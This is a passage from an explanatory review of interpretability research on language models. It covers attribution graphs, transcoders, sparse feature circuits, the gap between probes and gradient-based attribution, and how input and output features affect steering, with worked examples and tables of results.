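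The graph that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail has 86 nodes and two main routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, features that detect the start of the clause "that the managers like" help move the singular or plural information to the end of the clause, just before the verb. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted preserve only 21% of the model's performance, so the interpretation leaves out most of what the model does.

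A graph can also show that one behaviour has several causes. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped texts on which the model seemed to work in similar ways, and one group consisted of places where it predicted "to". The graph for this group contained two mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can follow immediately, as in "excited to", and the other responds to an object between the verb and "to", as in "asked us to". A ranked list of features would have mixed the two.

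### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to correct a classifier that had learned to rely on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using Pythia-70M's internal activity on short biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so detecting gender was enough to classify them correctly.

The circuit for the classifier's output contained 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it and the tokens whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession. One of the 55 fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that fires on "nurse" and "RN".

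They then set the 55 features to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
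| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edit nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although the researchers had no examples of male nurses or female professors to learn from. When they instead used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%. This is good evidence that attribution found features the classifier relied on. It is weaker evidence about the connections between them, because the edit needed only the list of features and their labels. The model was also very small, and larger models may represent gender across many more features.

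### Replacing the MLPs

The edges in a sparse feature circuit are slopes at one point, so they have the same weaknesses as gradient scores. MLPs cause much of the difficulty. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing a connection through all of them can make the circuit too large to handle.

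A transcoder is an alternative to an SAE. Both use a few active features, but an SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The transcoder can therefore replace the MLP in the calculation, which lets researchers trace an effect from feature to feature without going through the neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

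ŷ_ℓ = (the sum of aₛdₛ,ℓ over all features s in layers 1 to ℓ),

where aₛ is the feature's activation and dₛ,ℓ is its decoder direction for layer ℓ. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

For each prompt, the team builds a modified copy of the model called the local replacement model. They run the original model and save its attention weights and normalisation factors. In the copy, they replace the MLPs with the transcoder, hold the saved values fixed, and add back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction. The copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

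Holding attention and normalisation fixed makes everything between two features linear. Before its threshold, a feature t receives an input equal to the sum of its incoming edges:

input to t = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + a₃w₃ₜ + …

Each weight w measures how much one unit of an earlier feature's activation changes the input to t's encoder through the residual stream, with attention held fixed. Tokens and errors also have edges to t. Within the replacement model, these direct effects add up exactly, so they need no correction for curvature. For example, if a Texas feature receives 2.0 from a Dallas feature, 0.5 from a feature for "state" and −0.3 from an error, its input is 2.2. One backward pass from t gives all its incoming edges. The team calls the graph of these edges an attribution graph.

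Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, so letting features write to several layers shortens the paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph replaced with features in the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues also found that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the per-layer graph, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism.

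### Which nodes to keep

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues replace each edge with its absolute value and divide by the total coming into the same node, so that every node's incoming shares add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence of each node on each other node along all possible paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

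where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers paths of one step, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on.

Suppose the "Austin" logit receives 3 from a feature that promotes "Austin" and 1 from a Texas feature, so their shares are 75% and 25%. The Austin-promoting feature receives 2 from the Texas feature, 1 from a feature that promotes capitals, and −1 from an error, so their shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. The Texas feature's influence on the logit is 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 through the Austin-promoting feature, or 0.625 in total.

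The error has an influence of 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, even though it pushes against "Austin". Influence therefore doesn't show whether an effect is for or against an answer, and two routes whose effects cancel in the model both add to the influence score.

By default, the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. On one prompt, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236. Researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

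### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or directly through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

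The graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features that respond to "Dallas" in the prompt activate features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions. Features that respond to "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital-promoting features together activate features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues checked this in the original model by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and Austin groups but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group that promotes capitals and the Austin group but left the Texas group largely unchanged. The route through Texas and the route through "capital" are therefore mostly separate until they reach the Austin group.

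Suppressing the Dallas group changed which state capital the model named, while suppressing the capital-promoting group made it give completions that weren't capitals. The Dallas features show that a feature can respond to a word in the prompt and still drive the answer, mainly by activating other features.

In the strongest test, the team replaced the middle step. They ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified its California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with other places also changed the answer, but places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

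The team set features to negative multiples of their original activations, which is a stronger intervention than ablation (setting them to zero). If an effect is linear, changing an activation from 3 to −3 has twice the effect of changing it to zero. Ameisen and colleagues report that ablation often doesn't change the model's prediction. The experiment shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not that removing any single Texas feature would change it.

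An indirect effect can also cross many tokens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Steering these features there changed the probability of the final word, but steering them at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

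### Do the graphs match the original model?

The replacement model's output exactly matches the original's on the prompt the researchers built it for, but only because they added the errors back. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that agreement on one input is weak evidence because two very different functions can have the same value at one point.

A harder test leaves out the errors and lets the replacement model compute its own attention. In the 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on its own task prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable. Even perfect agreement wouldn't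 show that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the original model, one at a time, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence through the whole graph predicted these changes best, its direct edge to the output came second, and its activation came last. Including the paths through other features therefore predicts a feature's effect better than using its direct edge alone.

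Lindsey and colleagues also tested effects between features. The influence that the graph assigns to one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first changed the second's activation. This is a good result for a method that covers so many pairs, but the correlation ignores the sign of the effects. It may also be somewhat inflated, because the experiments hold attention fixed and set the MLP outputs of a few layers to values calculated in advance. Direct effects are therefore almost certain to appear as predicted, and only effects that pass through a further feature provide a real test. For this reason, the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

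A third test compared how the same small change spread through the replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The match worsened over further layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. Long paths are therefore less reliable than short ones, and after many layers an effect's size is less reliable than its direction.

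*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model, and applies to the original only if the substitute is faithful. But the paper accepts that the Sacramento swap provides some independent evidence, because the original model gave the answer. If the substitute had misrepresented the original's computation, many of the predicted effects would probably not have appeared. The swap supports the main steps in the Dallas graph more than its details, because it changed whole groups of features.

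One proposed remedy is to train a transcoder to match the original MLP's mechanism as well as its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Jacobian matching, which penalises the transcoder when its slopes differ from the MLP's. This should help especially with small changes, because slopes determine how such changes spread.

### Tests on other models

Anthropic fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed *circuit-tracer*, Anthropic's open-source version of the method. The software computes the graphs and lets users check them by setting features to chosen values.

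*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared graphs for several prompts, including the Dallas and Oakland ones. When the city changed, 64% of early-layer features carried over. Features that promote a particular word appeared later, at layer 16 on average compared with layer 6. This fits with shared early processing followed by specialised output features, although a feature that appears in both graphs may have a different effect in each.

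*DifFRACT* (2026) tested graphs for FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that generates images. The study ablated one feature at a time in the original model and compared the change in a later feature with the graph's prediction. The predictions were about as accurate as those of Ameisen and colleagues, but the tests differed somewhat, and the 86 target features came from the study's case studies, not a random sample. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that processes images and text, but still relied on human experts to derive the final circuits.

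*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) searches the graphs for structural patterns that distinguish faulty reasoning steps from sound ones. Such a pattern can help detect errors without causing them, just as some features predict wrong answers but have little effect on those answers.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does.

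The most serious gap is that the method holds attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributes the answer "B" to features for the token after "(b)", which leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. On further investigation, they found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. A feature that works only by changing where later tokens attend can therefore drive the answer but have no influence in the graph. The validation experiments also held attention fixed, so they could not detect the omission.

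Ameisen and colleagues suggest scoring pairs of features, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. If each token has 100 active features, every pair of tokens has 10,000 feature pairs to score.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the features that promote declining are off. The team found them by comparing a prompt about Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active on at least one of the two. Matched prompts are also the remedy in ordinary attribution, and using them requires some idea of what to compare.

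Finally, errors have no incoming edges, so any path that reaches one stops there. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the problem can be much worse on unusual text. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled letters, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph showed which features promoted the refusal but not what in the request had activated them.

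## Can activation patterns over many prompts find the features that matter?

A feature's activation on a single prompt does not show how the answer would change without that feature. Researchers often use many prompts to search for features that affect the answer. They correlate each feature's activation with an output, compare its average activation on two kinds of text, or train a probe to predict the output from the model's activity. For example, if the California feature is more active whenever the model is more confident in "Sacramento", it seems reasonable to infer that the feature contributes to that confidence.

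These methods find features that vary with an answer. Some of those features drive the answer, but others may have no effect on it. The methods can also miss a feature that affects the answer if it hardly varies across the sampled prompts.

### Earlier evidence from images and grammar

Before SAEs became common, Morcos and colleagues tested whether units in image networks that respond mainly to one class, such as cats, matter more than other units. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), a unit's selectivity is

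(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that is active only on cats has a selectivity of 1.

The DeepMind team set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this rise was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. The team concluded that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but are no more important (DeepMind, 2018).

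The loss covers every class, so it would understate the importance of a unit that matters only for cats. Redundancy is another concern. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a later study got the same result for single units, but found signs that selectivity is beneficial when the study removed many units cumulatively.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the information that a probe can read from it. They trained a linear probe to detect a grammatical property in BERT's internal vectors, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they compared how well BERT predicted words after this removal with how well it did after removing the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for three of the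 six properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing | Word accuracy before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe detected the start of a phrase far better than chance, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across all six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much BERT's predictions worsened without the property, although six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

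Whether BERT uses a property can also depend on the task. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Both drops were small, but larger than those from removing random directions.

### Directions that the prompts never vary

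Guo and colleagues give a more general reason why activation patterns can fail. Suppose a model's internal vector has two entries, and three prompts produce the vectors (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1). The output measure M is 1, 2 and 3. At least two different models fit these observations:

- In model A, M equals the first entry.
- In model B, M equals the first entry plus five times the amount by which the second entry exceeds 1.

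On these prompts the second entry is always 1, so the two models give identical outputs. But if we set the second entry to zero, M stays the same in model A and falls by 5 in model B. Every correlation, class average and probe calculated from the three prompts is the same for both models, so we can't use them to predict the effect of this change. Adding more prompts would not help if their second entry was also 1.

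If the prompts' activation vectors do not differ along a direction, we cannot tell from those prompts how a change in that direction would affect the model's answer. The effect could be of any size and either sign, unless we already know something about how the model responds to unfamiliar changes.

Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the activation vectors in a group could differ in at most ten independent directions. In the four models they tested, these vectors have between 768 and 4,096 entries at each token. When they steered along a feature's decoder direction, typically more than 99.9% of the change lay outside the directions in which a group's prompts differed.

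Larger and more varied collections would cover more directions, so this percentage describes the study's samples rather than a limit on natural text. But Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by answer and length because a probe fitted to a varied mixture mostly picks up differences between the groups. These differences typically accounted for 63% to 82% of the probe's slope. In such a mixture, a feature could look important for the model's confidence in "Sacramento" just because it is more active on prompts about California than on prompts about France.

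The limit applies to someone who has only a record of activations and outputs. Anyone who can run a backward pass through the model can calculate how M would respond to a small change in the activations in any direction, including directions that no prompt varies.

### Two features that always agree

Activation patterns can also mislead when a feature does vary. In another example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates are identical on every prompt and the model uses only the second. Call the coordinates features A and B, and suppose M equals the activation of B:

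| Prompt | Feature A | Feature B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both features correlate perfectly with M. A straight line fitted to A and M has a slope of 1, which predicts that raising A by 1 would raise M by 1. But M would not change, because the model ignores A. The same prediction for B is correct. Since the columns for A and B are identical, we can't calculate from this table which feature affects M. We can find out from the gradient of M, which is 0 with respect to A and 1 with respect to B.

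A prompt on which A and B differ would also settle the question, but such a prompt may be rare or may not exist if both features depend on the same earlier information. Real features are seldom identical, but many overlap heavily. Guo and colleagues report that, by an approximate measure, about 99% of the variation along a typical selected feature's direction could be predicted from the model's activity in other directions. This may be partly because SAEs often split a concept into several related features.

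### Three sources of disagreement

To compare the two approaches, Guo and colleagues use a probe to predict the effect of an intervention. They fit a straight line between M and the strength of the model's activity along a feature's decoder direction at the last token. The probe's prediction is the line's slope times the average change that the intervention makes to that activity. They compare this prediction with the attribution averaged over the same prompts and prove that the difference always splits into three parts.

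Part of the difference between the probe and the gradient comes from curvature across prompts. Suppose M = x³, where x is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. The probe describes how M differs between prompts, so it gives the slope of the line through these two points, which is 1. The gradient describes how M responds to a small change in x on each prompt, and it is 3 at both points.

Another part comes from activity that varies with the feature but that the intervention leaves unchanged, as with the two identical features. Tokens that the probe does not read also contribute to this part. If a feature fires on "California" early in the prompt but never on the last token, a probe that reads only the last token predicts that ablating the feature will do nothing.

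The remaining part arises when the size of the change and the model's sensitivity vary together. Ablation changes an activation most where it is highest, and the model may also be most sensitive there. Suppose M = x²/4, where x is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. Ablation lowers x by 1 on average, and the average slope is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated fall in M of 0.5. But the slope is 1 on the prompts where x is 2. The attribution is 2 × 1 = 2 on those prompts and 0 on the others, so it averages 1.

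The probe is correct in this example. Completely removing x lowers M from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so M falls by 0.5 on average. The attribution is twice as large because it ignores curvature. The three parts explain why the predictions disagree, but only real interventions can show which is more accurate.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues ran such interventions in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, completing antonyms and doing arithmetic. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others, using the log-probability of the full correct answer as M.

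Many of the features were selected with FDFI, a method that scores how important each feature is for predicting the output while allowing for correlations between features. For the task of naming a country's language, FDFI selected 39 features in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating the top-ranked feature on "In Turkey, people commonly speak" raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 34.9% to 35.3%. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, though this changed the internal vectors a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both effects closely. But the team chose this example using a rule that required features selected by attribution to have larger effects than those selected by FDFI, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

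The main test ablated one feature at a time at every token except the first. The table covers ablations that had some effect. The correlations show how well the predicted effects matched the measured ones within each task.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
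| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

This is some of the best evidence that gradients predict the direction of a feature's effect, including for features that oppose the answer. But in the two Gemma models, gradients predicted the size of the effects only moderately well.

The probe used only the last token and predicted no change when a feature was inactive there. The team counted each such prediction as wrong, which is why the probe's figures look worse than guessing. When the probe's prediction and the attribution were both large enough to matter, they had the same sign for 217 of 331 combinations of feature and task, which is better than chance but still unreliable. Reversing the probe's predictions would therefore not make it accurate.

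Probes that used a feature's average activation over the whole prompt rarely predicted zero, but they typically predicted effects 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution. The predicted sign disagreed with the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the groups of prompts were small. In a separate comparison of steering predictions, simulations showed that noise could explain the overall rate of opposite signs but not the difference in size. The evidence is clearer where the probe's slope and the attribution both differed significantly from zero. Their signs were opposite in 27 of 141 such cases among features chosen by FDFI, and in 22 of 80 among features chosen for their large probe slopes.

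The team also steered the features that had large probe slopes, using small steps. The attribution matched the typical measured effect to within about 0.1%, while the probe's prediction was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The steps were so small that they usually changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so we would expect the measured effects to agree closely with the gradient.

The attribution was less accurate for larger steps. When the team pushed features chosen by FDFI by as much as their maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 4% to 24% of cases. At five times the maximum, this rose to 65% to 74%. The attribution was then no longer a good estimate, though it was still nearly always closer to the measured effect than the probe was. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at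 ten times its maximum, so a gradient from an ordinary run may be a poor predictor of the effects of steering that strong.

### A mixed result for selecting features

A method that predicts effect sizes poorly can still produce a useful shortlist of features. Guo and colleagues therefore used several methods to choose up to ten features per task, ablated the features in each set together on prompts that the attribution method had not used, and compared the average change in M. The table counts how many of the 28 combinations of model and task had a larger effect from the features chosen by attribution.

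| Attribution compared with | Larger effect with attribution |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 28 of 28 |
| A rank test between high and low outputs | 28 of 28 |
| Size of the probe's slope | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in average activation between high and low outputs | 24 of 28 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 |

In Gemma 2 2B, FDFI did better than attribution on average. Its sets changed M by about 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.51 for attribution. Choosing features by the difference in their average activation did about as well as attribution in this model. Across all four models, attribution had a higher average than FDFI, but results varied enough between tasks that the true difference could be zero or slightly favour FDFI.

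The comparison was uneven in both directions. FDFI used the 7,063 selection prompts, while the other methods chose features from at most 200 prompts per task. However, the attribution method looked for the set with the largest combined effect, which favoured features that push in the same direction. Ranking by absolute correlation can put features with opposite effects into one set, where they partly cancel. This difference may explain some of attribution's advantage over simple correlation.

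FDFI's success shows that activation patterns can help find features that matter. FDFI may do well in Gemma 2 2B because it accounts for correlations between features, but the experiment did not isolate the reason.

### A probe for truth

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B factual statements about subjects such as cities and chemical elements. They told it to give the wrong answer when judging each statement "True" or "False". A probe from earlier work distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

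The team ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. One ranking used how closely each feature's decoder direction aligned with the probe's. The other used the absolute slope of the logit difference between "True" and "False" with respect to each feature's activation, averaged over the statements. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and lists of other lengths overlapped by similar percentages. Two random lists of 100 would share less than one feature on average, so the rankings were related, but most of the features that the probe weighted heavily were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

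Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Every output was still "True" or "False", so the model had not simply broken down. The gap was smaller when the team ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

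The gradient ranking in this study is not attribution, because it leaves out the activation. Features that are rarely active can therefore rank high, which may be why the 16 features with the largest slopes flipped only 5.4% of answers. Every set in the table contains 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
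| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest slopes | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ignoring the sign of the slope also puts features that push towards "True" and those that push towards "False" in the same list. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% with 96 removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the last ones removed had the opposite effect to the earlier ones.

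The learned mask is an important exception. It selects a small set of features that can reproduce the probe's output, using each feature's activation as well as its alignment with the probe. It found the features with the largest effect on the answer without using the model's later layers. Only 3 of its 16 features were among the 16 most aligned with the probe.

The mask probably succeeded because the model's answer depends on the probe's direction. When the team removed that direction entirely, 18.1% of answers flipped, almost the same as with the mask's 16 features. Features that account for most of the activity along such a direction should also account for much of its effect. With a probe for information that the model doesn't use, such as the phrase boundaries in BERT, the same procedure could reproduce the probe's output perfectly and still select features with no effect. We would therefore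 have to test whether the direction affects the answer before using the procedure to select features.

Flipping the model's answers did not make it honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features therefore seem to support the answer "True" whether or not it is correct. Tiwari and colleagues studied mainly one model, one layer and one task, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

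### Reasoning or its wording?

Researchers often look for features for abstract abilities by comparing average activations on two kinds of text. To find features for reasoning, for example, they compare ordinary text with passages in which a model works through a problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two kinds of text also differ in wording. Reasoning text often includes words such as "wait", "but" and "let".

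For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the team selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, although the team counted even small increases.

A language model then looked for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features. It wrote passages that contained no reasoning but still activated a feature, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that the feature stopped firing. None of the 248 met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem. The criteria were strict, because they required that a feature's activation not depend on wording at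 all, and the same language model that wrote the counterexamples made the final judgement.

Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training itself favours such cues. Suppose a reasoning passage always produces a signal of size 1 for a recurring word such as "wait". The rest of the reasoning also produces a signal of total size 1, but varies from passage to passage and is spread over 100 directions, so each direction gets about 0.1. If the penalty on activations subtracts 0.3 from every signal and sets anything smaller to zero, the word keeps an activation of 0.7 and almost everything else becomes zero. The SAE would then have a clear feature for the word but none for the reasoning. This simplified model doesn't rule out that many features represent reasoning jointly.

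These tests mostly measure what the features respond to, not whether they affect answers. In a small steering experiment on Gemma 3 12B, the team amplified three of the features. Amplifying one left accuracy on competition mathematics unchanged, and amplifying either of the other two reduced it. On difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. Some of these features can clearly affect the output when amplified, but such strong steering could have disrupted the model in ways unrelated to reasoning.

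### Uses of activation statistics

Activation statistics are still useful for shortlisting features. They require no backward pass, so researchers can calculate them over huge collections of text and then use attribution and ablation on a much smaller set of features. The shortlist should be long, since an important feature can rank low, like the one ranked 23rd on the Turkish example.

Activation strength can also help identify groups of features that matter. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded which features were active at the answer when five models responded directly and when they first wrote out their reasoning. Ablating the features active in both cases greatly reduced the probability of the answer. Ablating an equal number of the most active features reduced it slightly more, while ablating random features from outside the shared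 set had almost no effect. The most active features at that position therefore include much of what the answer depends on, but ablating so many at once cannot show which ones matter.

In the same study, the similarity of the activation patterns only weakly predicted how much the shared features mattered. When similarity was above its median, ablating the shared features had an above-median effect about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

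Activations are the right evidence for describing what a feature responds to, and they can be enough to predict things such as a likely error. But a probe used for prediction may stop working when the usual association no longer holds. For example, a reasoning detector that relies on the phrase "Let's break down" would miss a solution written in a different style.

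## Does a feature that drives one answer drive others?

An attribution score applies to one prompt and one pair of candidate answers. The California feature in Claude 3 Sonnet drove the answer to the question about the state capital but had little effect on the answer about the team's biggest rival. Shu and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, even answers to two questions about the same passage can depend on different features.

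If a feature that drives one answer tends to drive others, researchers can measure each feature once and start with the ones most likely to matter. The evidence suggests that some features are much better placed than others to affect the output. It gives far less support to the stronger idea that a feature has the same effect whenever it fires.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which directly influence the tokens the model produces. They score each feature separately for each role, and both scores use the 20 tokens that get the highest values when the feature's decoder direction is multiplied by the unembedding.

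To calculate the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the 20 tokens the feature favours. A feature that fires on "primary" and favours "primary" therefore gets a high input score.

The output score requires an intervention. The team runs the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raises the feature's activation by ten times that of the prompt's most active feature. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest and calculate

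(1 − r/V) × p,

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this number minus its value without the intervention, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even for a token ranked 100th, the factor in brackets is 0.9996. In practice, the score is almost the same as the probability of the highest-ranked favoured token.

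Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer, 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, though the definitions allow it.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, which fires on "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

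The exceptions with high scores on both measures often promote a word that commonly follows their most favoured token. For example, a feature whose most favoured token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over. Arad and colleagues suggest that such features may be less suitable for steering despite their high output scores.

These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and Deng, who found no split between early and late layers in Gemma 2. In their analysis, decoder directions that favour a coherent group of tokens were common in the first layers, rarer in the middle and common again at the end. The conflict probably arises because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so an early feature that represents the word "primary" appears to promote that word when one looks only at the weights. The output score can distinguish features that represent a word from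 features that promote it, because it is computed by running the model and measuring whether the word becomes more likely.

### Do output features steer better?

If output scores measure a lasting ability to affect the output, features with high scores should be better for steering. Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how many of that feature's 20 favoured tokens appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features, and keeping only those with output scores of at least 0.9 raised it to 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain came from choosing later layers, but filtering within those layers still raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

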